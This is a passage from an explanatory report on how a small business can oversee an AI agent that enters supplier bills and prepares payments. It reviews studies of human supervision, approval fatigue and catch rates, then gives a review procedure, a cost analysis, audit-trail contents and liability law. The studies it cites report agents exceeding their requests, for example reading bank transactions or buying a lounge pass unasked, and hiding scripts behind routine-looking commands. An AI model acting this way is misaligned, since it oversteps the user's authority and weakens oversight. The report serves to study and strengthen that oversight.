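One program had to total a member's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. A reviewer who reran the supplied example might miss this error, but one who entered a charge and an equal refund would notice it immediately because the balance should be zero.

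Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far people got on the tasks with silent defects:

| What the participant did | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the required tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Understood what the evidence meant | 30 |
| Fixed the defect | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. Nearly everyone tried to check, but many chose checks that couldn't reveal the problem, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to look over its own code. Similarly, an owner who replays a recording of the agent entering a bill for paper can't tell from it that the paper was for resale.

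People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others. They probably spent some of the extra time repairing the defect, so the difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers catch more defects.

People seemed to be more careful after a visible failure, but not for long. They fixed 12 of the 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the size of the drop is very uncertain. Participants also fixed more silent defects in the second half of the experiment (51%, up from 28%), after they had seen their results from the first half, although practice may explain some of the improvement.

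The 39% figure doesn't apply directly to office work. Comparing an amount with a supplier's bill takes an owner seconds and is much easier than finding a gap in someone else's code. The study's tasks were also short, and some participants said they would have checked more if the stakes had been higher. But accounting software accepts the wrong supplier if the entry is valid, just as the supplied tests passed faulty code, and reviewers may take either result as proof that the work is right.

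Errors of judgement, such as a wrong category, are probably most like the silent defects, because the reviewer has to think of what might be wrong. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no clear difference. The two groups had only seven and six people, but the results suggest that a bookkeeper who knows the firm's accounts would make a better reviewer than someone who mainly knows AI.

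### Watching the agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) studied how people supervise an agent on websites designed to manipulate users, for example with a pre-ticked box. Twenty-two people did eight tasks alone and supervised OpenAI's Operator on eight others. They watched recordings of Operator, which they could pause, let run, or skip if they disagreed with the agent.

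Supervisors did better than people working alone on ten of the 16 tasks, equally well on four and worse on two, which is a little weaker than the paper's description of supervision as helping in 14. Averaged across the tasks, people avoided the manipulation 72% of the time alone and 85% of the time as supervisors. The gain was especially large for preselected options, from 33% to 80%. That is encouraging for a bill form on which the agent might leave today's date in place, though only about 11 people did each task in each condition.

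Supervisors often avoided a trick without noticing it. They stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as agreeing to terms without scrolling through them. Stopping counted as avoiding the trick in the experiment, but a firm still has to complete tasks such as paying bills.

Supervising the agent also narrowed people's attention to whatever it had selected. One participant said of the alternatives, "I did not even see other ones." An owner who watches the agent select Northgate Supply Co. might likewise never look at the supplier listed above it.

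Following the agent also took effort. Eight participants described switching between the agent's written plan and the changing screen, and 13 had to guess why the agent had made a choice. An owner who watched all 300 steps of a month's bills would have the same trouble for much longer.

### Approval fatigue

People who get many approval prompts may stop reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. In the experiment described earlier, Anthropic found that testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An owner who had to approve every step of a month's bills would reach the fiftieth prompt during the third bill.

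In ordinary use of Anthropic's coding agent, people approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably safe, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. The same users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, so they evidently exercise judgement when there is something substantial to judge. Anthropic published these figures to support its decision to replace most prompts with automatic review, but there is similar evidence from elsewhere. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) describes software practitioners who grew less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when they were in a hurry.

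Dissanayake and colleagues trace the problem to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper on the "ironies of automation". Bainbridge pointed out that automating routine work turns people into supervisors and takes away the practice they need to step in when something fails. Later researchers found that people monitor a machine less closely when it is usually right, a tendency they call automation complacency.

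*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people accepted consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs looked like familiar boilerplate. It also cites evidence that a warning's design strongly affects whether it works, so habituation isn't a reason to give up on warnings.

Tired users can also switch approval prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of AI agents misusing files, mostly from users of coding agents. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, a prompt appeared but gave the user too little information to judge the action, for instance by showing a routine-looking command that ran a hidden script. Some reports fall into both groups.

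These counts don't measure how often approval fails, because people rarely report the approval prompts that worked. Only 158 of the reports describe confirmed harm, and the rest describe possible attacks or weaknesses. The counts do show why a firm can't solve the problem by adding prompts. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates reviewers who tire and finds that asking them to approve more actions can let more dangerous ones through.

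Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or buying a $25 airport lounge pass.

Some participants had to approve every action. Others first set a rule for each type of action: allow it, ask about it or never do it. The rules reduced the average number of prompts from 18 to 10.9, but people didn't use the remaining prompts more carefully:

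| | Approve every action | Set rules first |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts for actions beyond the task | 238 | 199 |
| Approved | 96 (40%) | 133 (67%) |

People who had set rules may have assumed that anything that reached them was already acceptable. They had also chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which put off most of the decisions.

Not all of these approvals were mistakes. For example, 30 of the 34 people who saw every action let the agent phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome. The session took about 11 minutes, too short to test the fatigue that builds up over weeks. Yan added some participants to the rules group later, so the comparison was not fully random.

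### Prompts that show more

Hossain and colleagues tested whether better information helps people catch agents' errors. Eighty unpaid volunteers each made 12 decisions about an agent's proposed actions. Half of the actions broke an instruction from the user.

In one scenario, the user tells the agent to send an auditor only summary totals from some supplier invoices. The agent later asks to send the auditor a file called report.csv. The recipient is right and the file name looks harmless, but the agent built the file from the raw invoice rows.

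The researchers compared four prompts, each seen by 20 people:

| What the prompt shows | Unsafe actions approved | Safe actions approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Also the exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Also the user's instruction and a log in time order | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

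Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Stating the consequence may have reduced unsafe approvals further, but after statistical adjustment, the result is compatible with anything from about 20 percentage points fewer to 4 points more.

The most detailed prompt took people 17 seconds longer than the short description. That would add about four minutes a month for someone with 15 payments to review, which is little time for stopping many more mistakes. But people who saw this prompt still approved nearly a quarter of the unsafe actions, and participants found both detailed prompts more demanding.

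### When errors are rare

In most of these experiments, errors were far more common than they would be in a pile of supplier bills:

| Experiment | How common errors were | Caught |
|---|---|---|
| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, last study | Half of the answers | 54% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | One-third of the tasks had silent defects | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | Half of the actions | 45% |
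| Yan, every action approved | 7 actions in 18 | 60% |
| Anthropic | One command per session | 14% |

People caught the smallest share of errors in the experiment where errors were rarest. The experiments differ in many other ways, so this doesn't prove that rarity was the cause, but the drop over Anthropic's longer sessions and the older work on complacency both support that explanation. If one bill in 100 is wrong, an owner with 15 bills a month will go more than six months on average between errors, and may no longer be checking carefully when the next one comes.

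An owner may also never learn how many errors they missed. In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), people who said they had experienced a type of failure rated it as more noticeable than people who thought it plausible but said they hadn't experienced it. This may be because some people in the second group had experienced it without noticing.

Low catch rates also change the earlier estimate for checking a $1,240.50 payment. If the reviewer catches 80% of errors, a $1 check pays for itself when more than about one payment in 1,000 is wrong. That threshold rises to about one in 500 if the reviewer catches 40%, and to about one in 170 at 14%. Checking payments can still make sense at these rates, but it prevents much less loss than the person responsible for the check may believe.

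Reviewers who miss errors also need larger samples. A reviewer who notices only 40% of errors has to check 149 bills, instead of 59, to rule out an error rate of 5%.

### What might help reviewers

Comparing the result with a source document is the most promising habit, but none of these studies tested it directly. The closest evidence is that people did better when Hossain and colleagues showed them the user's original instruction, though the same prompt also added a log. In the clinical research described earlier, entering data twice and comparing the two versions roughly halved the error rate. Checking an amount against a supplier's bill also exposes an error even if the reviewer didn't suspect one. This avoids the main weakness in the programming experiment, where many people ran checks that couldn't expose the defect.

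Researchers have tested lists of an agent's assumptions only as part of larger designs. Participants praised the lists in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' specification, and two used them to find errors. The final display also listed assumptions, but people caught no more wrong answers with it. A list can help only if it includes the assumption that matters. If an agent writes "I assumed the paper was for office use," the owner can correct it, but the list will omit any assumption the agent did not identify. For this reason, some participants worried when a list was short or empty.

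None of these studies tested whether people should judge the result before reading the agent's account of it. Doing so may help, because people accepted wrong answers because the process looked reasonable, and supervisors tended to look only where the agent had looked. An owner who first reads the supplier, amount and dates in the saved record can judge them without being swayed by a confident summary.

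The agent's account is still useful afterwards. Participants sometimes caught an error because the agent had taken a different route than they would have, and several found it hard to judge an answer without knowing how the agent had reached it. An owner who finds the wrong Northgate in a record can use the log to see where the agent chose it and whether it did the same with other bills.

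## A review procedure for a small business

An owner can read every bill if there are only 15 a month. Reading 200 takes most of a working day, and the experiments on reviewers suggest that many errors would still get through. The procedure below is for an invented wholesaler of paper and office goods whose staff are an owner, an office manager, and a warehouse manager who orders and receives stock. Their agent enters 200 supplier bills a month, prepares the payments and drafts a monthly report, which also goes to the bank that lent the firm money.

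The calculations rest on these assumptions, which a real firm should replace with its own figures:

| Assumption | Value |
|---|---|
| Average bill | $400 |
| Staff time | $30 an hour |
| Entering a bill by hand | 4 minutes ($2.00) |
| Checking a saved bill against its documents | 2 minutes ($1.00) |
| Running the agent | $0.20 a bill |
| Large, new or unusual bills | 30 of the 200 |
| Average cost of an uncaught error in the records | $60 |

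Most errors in the records cost perhaps $20 to fix later. The average is higher because a few end up in a tax return or the report to the bank.

### Sorting the tasks

Two questions decide how to check each task. Can the firm undo the action, and would a record it already has reveal a mistake?

| | An existing record would reveal the error | No existing record would reliably reveal it |
|---|---|---|
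| **The firm can undo the action** | Reconciliation: the supplier and amount on a draft bill, the figures in a draft report | Sample audit: the category, and the month a cost belongs to |
| **The firm may not be able to undo it** | Release by a person: payments | No delegation yet: supplier bank details, tax filings, sending the report |

Bank details are in the bottom row because a mistake may go unnoticed until a payment reaches the wrong account. The office manager therefore makes any changes to them, after phoning the supplier on a number the firm already had.

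### Before the agent starts

1. The office manager tests the agent on past bills. They pick 60 at random from a month that the firm has already checked, delete those entries from a copy of the books and have the agent enter the bills there. A spreadsheet can compare the new entries with the old ones field by field, so the result doesn't depend on anyone's eyesight. Where they differ, someone looks at the bill, because the old entry may be the wrong one. The office manager also tries a few awkward cases, such as bills from both Northgates and a poor scan, but counts these separately because they aren't a random sample.

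2. The owner restricts what the agent can reach. It gets its own login to the accounting program, with permission to save drafts but not to pay bills, delete records or edit the supplier list. It gets no bank login. It prepares a list of payments, and the owner enters or uploads the list at the bank.

3. The owner limits what can leave the bank. Supplier payments come from a separate account, which holds only enough for the week's approved bills, about $20,000. A daily limit of $25,000 (assumed) would also stop anyone from sending the whole week's payments twice in a day.

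The agent is assumed to pass the trial if it gets no supplier or amount wrong and makes at most two other errors. With two errors in 60, the true error rate could still be about 10%, so the firm checks every bill during the first month.

Abdullahi (2026), in *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns*, reports that large banks are restricting agents' access for security reasons, which is also a practical reason to keep the agent out of the firm's bank account. If the firm wants its agent to read transactions, it should look for view-only access and confirm what the bank has granted.

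Wells Fargo's *Online Access Agreement* (2026; May version, updated in November) distinguishes users who can only view an account from those who can also make transactions. But if a firm makes an enrolled user an authorised signer, the bank may automatically give that user full access. The agreement also waives any two-signature rule for electronic transfers, so a firm that requires two signatures on its checks could wrongly assume that its online payments have the same protection.

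### Each week

4. The office manager fixes the control totals. They save each bill as it arrives in a folder that the agent can read but not change, and number it. Before each batch of 50 (assumed), they write down the count and the dollar total from the documents.

5. The agent enters the batch as drafts. Its instructions tell it to leave a bill open and ask if information is missing or two suppliers have similar names. The office manager then compares the totals. If they differ, the owner pays nothing from the batch until someone has found the reason.

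6. The office manager checks every large, new or unusual bill. They reopen the saved record and compare it with the supplier's document and the order. A bill is large if it exceeds $1,500 (assumed). It is new if it is the supplier's first, or the first since a change of bank details. It is unusual if it is more than twice the supplier's normal amount (assumed), has no order behind it or prompted a question from the agent. Northgate's $1,240.50 bill could escape all three tests, so the firm also keeps a list of suppliers with confusing names and treats their bills as unusual.

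7. The owner releases the payments, with the suppliers' documents open. For each bill, they compare the payee, account number and amount before they read anything the agent has written about it.

### At the end of the month

8. The warehouse manager reconciles the bank account. The agent may draft the matching, but the warehouse manager downloads the statement from the bank and compares the payments with the list that the owner approved. They also read the suppliers' statements. They suit this job because they didn't release the payments and know which goods actually arrived.

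9. The office manager checks 20 random bills (assumed) from the 170 that nobody has checked in full. A random-number generator picks them. If the category depends on why the firm bought something, the office manager asks the warehouse manager.

10. The owner traces every figure in the report to its source. The cash balance should match the bank statement, the amount owed should match the suppliers' statements, and the spending in each category should match a list of entries that the owner reads through. The owner sends the report.

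Tracing can miss two kinds of error. A figure can match its source and still be the wrong figure, as when the agents gave a cash balance after being asked for the change in cash. And a cost missing from the month leaves no figure to trace, so the owner also checks bills that arrived early in the new month for costs that belong to the old one. This would catch the December bill that the agent dated 4 January.

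Once the first month is over, the routine takes about five and a half hours a month, or $165. All the times are assumptions:

| Task | Person | Minutes a month |
|---|---|---|
| Number the bills and work out control totals | Office manager | 30 |
| Check 30 chosen and 20 random bills | Office manager | 100 |
| Release payments, at half a minute a bill | Owner | 100 |
| Read bank and supplier statements | Warehouse manager | 40 |
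| Trace 12 figures in the report | Owner | 60 |

### Whether the checking pays

Applied to a month's bills, the earlier formula for the value of a check becomes

expected loss avoided = items × error rate × share caught × average loss

Suppose 5% of bills contain an error and the office manager catches 40% of the errors. Checking all 200 bills then avoids 200 × 0.05 × 0.4 × $60 = $240 a month in errors and costs $200 in time.

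Checking only the 30 chosen bills and 20 random ones costs $50. How much it saves depends on how much of the risk lies in the chosen bills. If they account for 60% of the expected loss (assumed), the 50 bills together cover about 65% of it:

| Error rate | Share caught | All 200 bills: loss avoided | After $200 of time | 50 bills: loss avoided | After $50 of time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40% | $48 | −$152 | $31 | −$19 |
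| 1% | 80% | $96 | −$104 | $62 | +$12 |
| 5% | 40% | $240 | +$40 | $155 | +$105 |
| 5% | 80% | $480 | +$280 | $311 | +$261 |

Full review is the better choice only in the last row, and by only $19. Even that advantage depends on the office manager checking the two-hundredth bill as carefully as the fiftieth, which the evidence on fatigue makes doubtful.

Checking the 20 random bills costs $20 and avoids only about $2 to $23 of loss. The firm checks them mainly to find out which row of the table applies to it.

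The error rate could also be higher than 5%. In the test by Digits described earlier, the best setup put 13% of transactions in the wrong category, which would mean 26 bills a month here. If each mistake cost only $20 and the office manager caught 40% of them, reading every bill would avoid $208 in costs a month, just enough to pay for the reading. Giving each supplier a default category might cost less, but it wouldn't help with a supplier like Northgate, whose paper the firm both uses and sells.

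For payments, the earlier assumptions were that one in 500 goes to the wrong company and that the firm recovers a quarter of the money, so each error loses $300 on average. Having the owner release payments takes $50 of time a month. It avoids $96 in monthly losses if the owner catches 80% of these errors and $48 if they catch 40%, so at the lower rate it about breaks even on average. But a firm of three people may not survive one very bad month, and preventing a single $10,000 payment to a fraudster would cover the cost of this step for more than 16 years.

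### When doing the work by hand is cheaper

An agent saves nothing if checking its work takes as long as doing the work. Besides the check, each bill costs $0.20 for the agent and, if 5% of bills need a ten-minute correction (assumed), another $0.25 on average. Full review therefore costs more than manual entry whenever the check takes less than about a minute off the time needed to enter the bill. The times below are also assumptions:

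| Kind of bill | Enter by hand | Agent plus full review |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary bill (4 minutes to enter, 2 to check) | $2.00 | $1.45 |
| Monthly rent (2 minutes to enter, 1½ to check) | $1.00 | $1.20 |
| Bill whose category someone has to look into (6 minutes either way) | $3.00 | $3.45 |

The third kind is the one to watch for, because nearly all the work of choosing a category is finding out why the firm bought the goods. A reviewer has to repeat that work to check the category properly. The firm could have the warehouse manager write the purpose on the order, which would help whoever enters the bill, or it could choose not to give such bills to the agent.

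People also make mistakes when they enter bills, and the manual column leaves out the cost of those mistakes. Still, a firm should time itself on ten bills of each kind before assuming that delegation saves money.

### What the audit trail must hold

The audit trail is the stored record of what the agent saw, did and changed. The firm needs it to find the cause of an error, to search for others like it and possibly to argue with a bank or a software company about who should pay. For each bill, it should hold:

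- the supplier's document, exactly as it arrived, with its batch number
- the instructions and permissions that the agent had at the time
- screenshots from before and after each save
- the values the agent typed, the controls it clicked and its stated intention
- the saved record, reopened afterwards, and any later change with the name of whoever made it
- the name and version of the model and of the software around it
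- who approved the payment, when, and what they had in front of them

The last item is easy to overlook. In *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), the law firm Goodwin advises companies that provide payment agents to keep evidence of what a customer reviewed and authorised, when, and under what conditions. It warns that a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough. The business's own records matter because, as PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) points out, a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised.

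The agent shouldn't be able to edit or delete the audit trail. The screenshots will contain bank details, so the firm should restrict who can open them. It should also log the date when it withdraws any of the agent's permissions. *Wells Fargo's New Rule* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the bank's new terms tell customers to keep evidence that they revoked an agent's access and to produce it on request.

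### Planting errors to test the reviewer

If the office manager finds no errors in a month, the agent may have made none or the office manager may have missed them. To tell which, the warehouse manager can plant known errors. Each month, the warehouse manager alters four (an assumed number) of the 50 draft bills that the office manager will check, and keeps a private list of the changes. The planted errors should resemble real ones, such as the wrong Northgate, a date left as today's, goods for resale filed under "Supplies", or two swapped digits.

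The details matter here:

- They should plant a wrong amount after the control totals have matched. Otherwise the total will expose it, and the test won't measure the reviewer.
- They should use only drafts, and put every one right before the owner sees the payment list. An error that someone planted and forgot is a real error.
- To test the owner's release, they can mix a few false entries into a practice list that nobody uploads to the bank.

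A few planted errors give only a rough estimate of the catch rate. If the office manager finds eight of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If the manager has found 16 of 20 after five months, the range narrows to 56% to 94%. Both ranges are above the 40% in the cost table.

The office manager can also use the result to estimate roughly how many errors they missed. If they find three real errors in the bills they check and catch 75% of the planted ones, those bills probably had about 3 ÷ 0.75 = 4 real errors, with one still in the books. This works only if the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, and wrong categories are probably harder to spot than swapped digits.

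Planting errors may also keep reviewers alert, since the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues did better just after seeing something fail. Nobody seems to have tested this with supplier bills. Staff should know that the firm plants errors, but not when.

### When someone finds an error

Suppose the office manager finds a Northgate Supplies bill under Northgate Supply Co.

1. Stop. The office manager pauses the agent, and the owner holds every unpaid bill in the batch. If the money has already gone, the owner calls the bank the same day and then asks the other company to return it.
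2. Search for the same error. The log shows where the agent chose the wrong supplier. The office manager then checks every bill from either company back to the last point at which someone verified both. If the cause could affect other suppliers, such as a list that the agent never scrolled, the search has to cover them too.
3. Correct. A person makes the corrections, because the agent could repeat its mistake. They reverse the wrong entry and add a right one instead of deleting anything, so that the history stays readable. If the figure has reached the bank or a tax return, the owner corrects that as well.
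4. Record. The firm notes what happened, the likely cause, how someone found it, which earlier check should have caught it and what it cost.

The record is useful only if someone acts on it. If the agent confused two names, the owner can add them to the list of suppliers with easily confused names. If it left the default date in place, a rule in the accounting program may be able to hold bills with that date. The agent can then start again, and the office manager checks its next ten bills in full (assumed).

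### Changing the amount of review

Suppose the office manager checks 80 random bills over four months and finds no errors. If the manager notices about 80% of errors, the owner can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of ordinary bills are wrong. The owner can then relax one setting, such as raising the limit for a large bill from $1,500 to $2,500 (assumed), and wait another four months before relaxing the next. The owner keeps the procedure for releasing payments unchanged, because a clean sample of records is weak evidence about a rare and expensive mistake.

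The rule is meant to be hard to pass. An agent that gets 1% of bills wrong has about a 53% chance of four clean months, and one that gets 5% wrong has about a 4% chance.

Tightening should happen faster:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| One error in the random sample | Check 40 random bills next month instead of 20 |
| Two errors in the sample, or any wrong payee | Check every bill until a full month is clean |
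| The reviewer finds fewer than half of the planted errors | Change the reviewer or the method before adding more bills |
| A new model, or an update to the agent or the accounting program | Repeat the trial on 60 past bills, then check the next batch in full |
| A new kind of purchase, tax rule or bill layout | Treat the bills it affects as unusual for two months |

The numbers in the table are assumptions. Some alarms will be false, meaning that nothing has changed. If the agent gets 1% of bills wrong, the office manager will find at least one error in about 15% of monthly samples, compared with 56% if it gets 5% wrong. The firm can afford false alarms because the first response is checking only 20 more bills, which costs $20.

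An update restarts the count because the clean months came from a combination of model, software and settings that the firm no longer uses. A better model will probably pass the trial easily, but it may behave differently, and an agent that handled the old version of a form well can make mistakes on a redesigned one. Some changes, like Anthropic's new default approval mode, take effect without anyone at the firm choosing them. Before each batch, the office manager should therefore compare the version and settings in the log with last month's.

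### Who bears the loss from a wrong payment

If the firm pays Northgate Supply Co. by mistake, the firm rather than its bank will usually bear the loss, at least in the United States.

The best-known US protections cover consumers. Benton (2025) explains in *Consumer Liability for Unauthorized Transactions Under the Electronic Fund Transfer Act* that a consumer who reports a stolen debit card within two business days of learning of the theft can lose at most $50 to unauthorised transfers. The limit rises to $500 for a later report, and there may be no limit for transfers made more than 60 days after the bank sent the statement showing the first unauthorised transfer. A bank can't use its contract to make the consumer liable for more. But under CFPB's *§ 1005.2 Definitions*, part of the federal rule known as Regulation E, these protections apply only to accounts that exist primarily for personal,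 family or household purposes, so they don't cover the wholesaler's business account.

Consumers may not be protected from their own agents either. According to BankersOnline's *Electronic Fund Transfers (Regulation E)*, a transfer doesn't count as unauthorised if the consumer gave the login to the person who made it, unless the consumer has already told the bank to stop accepting that person's transfers. Goodwin reads the rule as covering AI agents, even those that exceed what the consumer intended. That reading could be disputed, because the regulation defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation and doesn't mention software. Law360's *AI Agents Raise Stakes For Banks As Legal Fights Loom* reports that lawyers think agents could test the limits of consumer law and lead to litigation.

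Business transfers come under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, which every state has adopted in nearly the same form. In New York's version, a payment order binds a customer who authorised it or who is bound by it under the law of agency (New York State Senate's *Authorized and Verified Payment Orders* (2025)). Even an unauthorised order generally binds the customer if the bank followed, in good faith, a commercially reasonable security procedure they had agreed on. The customer is not bound if it proves, among other things, that nobody it had entrusted with certain duties caused the order (Public.Law's *Unenforceability of Certain Verified Payment Orders*). A firm that gave the agent its login would probably find this hard to prove.

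New York State Senate's *Erroneous Payment Orders* (2014) contains a narrower exception for mistakes, which covers payments to the wrong payee, payments that are too large and accidental duplicates. It applies only if the firm sent the order under a security procedure for detecting errors and followed that procedure, and the bank would have detected the error if it had done the same. The firm then doesn't have to pay for a duplicate or a payment to the wrong payee, and for an excessive payment it owes only what it meant to send.

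The exception could apply if the bank has agreed to reject any payee outside an approved list but lets one through. If both Northgates are on the list, the procedure won't flag the payment, and the firm has to ask Northgate Supply Co. for its $1,240.50 back. An owner can ask the bank whether any of its procedures are meant to detect errors, since many may only confirm who sent the order.

The exception also has a deadline. After the bank notifies the firm of the payment, the firm must take ordinary care to find the error and report it within a reasonable time, at most 90 days. If it doesn't, the firm can be liable to the bank for the loss the delay caused, up to the amount of the order. Monthly reconciliation leaves time to meet the 90-day limit, though a reasonable time may be shorter.

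Some banks' contracts now cover AI agents. Wells Fargo's *We Are Updating Our Online Access Agreement* (2026), which took effect on 24 November, warns that requests through an outside AI tool "may be treated as if they came directly from you". The bank may also block such tools. Faisal reports that Citi, Bank of America and JPMorgan have taken similar positions. These terms may change, because PYMNTS's *California Scrutinizes Bank Terms That Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that the state is examining whether large banks are unfairly shifting losses to customers.

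The law is least clear on whether the firm can recover its loss from the company that supplied the agent. Goodwin says payment statutes leave this open, so a court would look at what the user said, how the agent interpreted it and what records exist. A written instruction to pay only Northgate Supplies, with a log showing that the agent chose the other company, would make a stronger case than "pay the Northgate bill". Much could also depend on the contract with the agent's supplier, which the owner should check for any cap on damages. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, also ask whether a company that supplies an AI agent acts as its customer's legal agent, which could bring duties of loyalty and care.

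The law firm Pinsent Masons considers it unclear who is liable in the UK when an agent gets a consumer's payment wrong. In July 2026 the government opened a consultation on payment services. Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?* explains that the consultation covers whether the rules on consent, authentication and unauthorised payments need to change for agents. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates payment firms, also plans a framework covering agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?* examines who should pay when a fraudster deceives the agent but no human, and concludes that regulation has yet to catch up.
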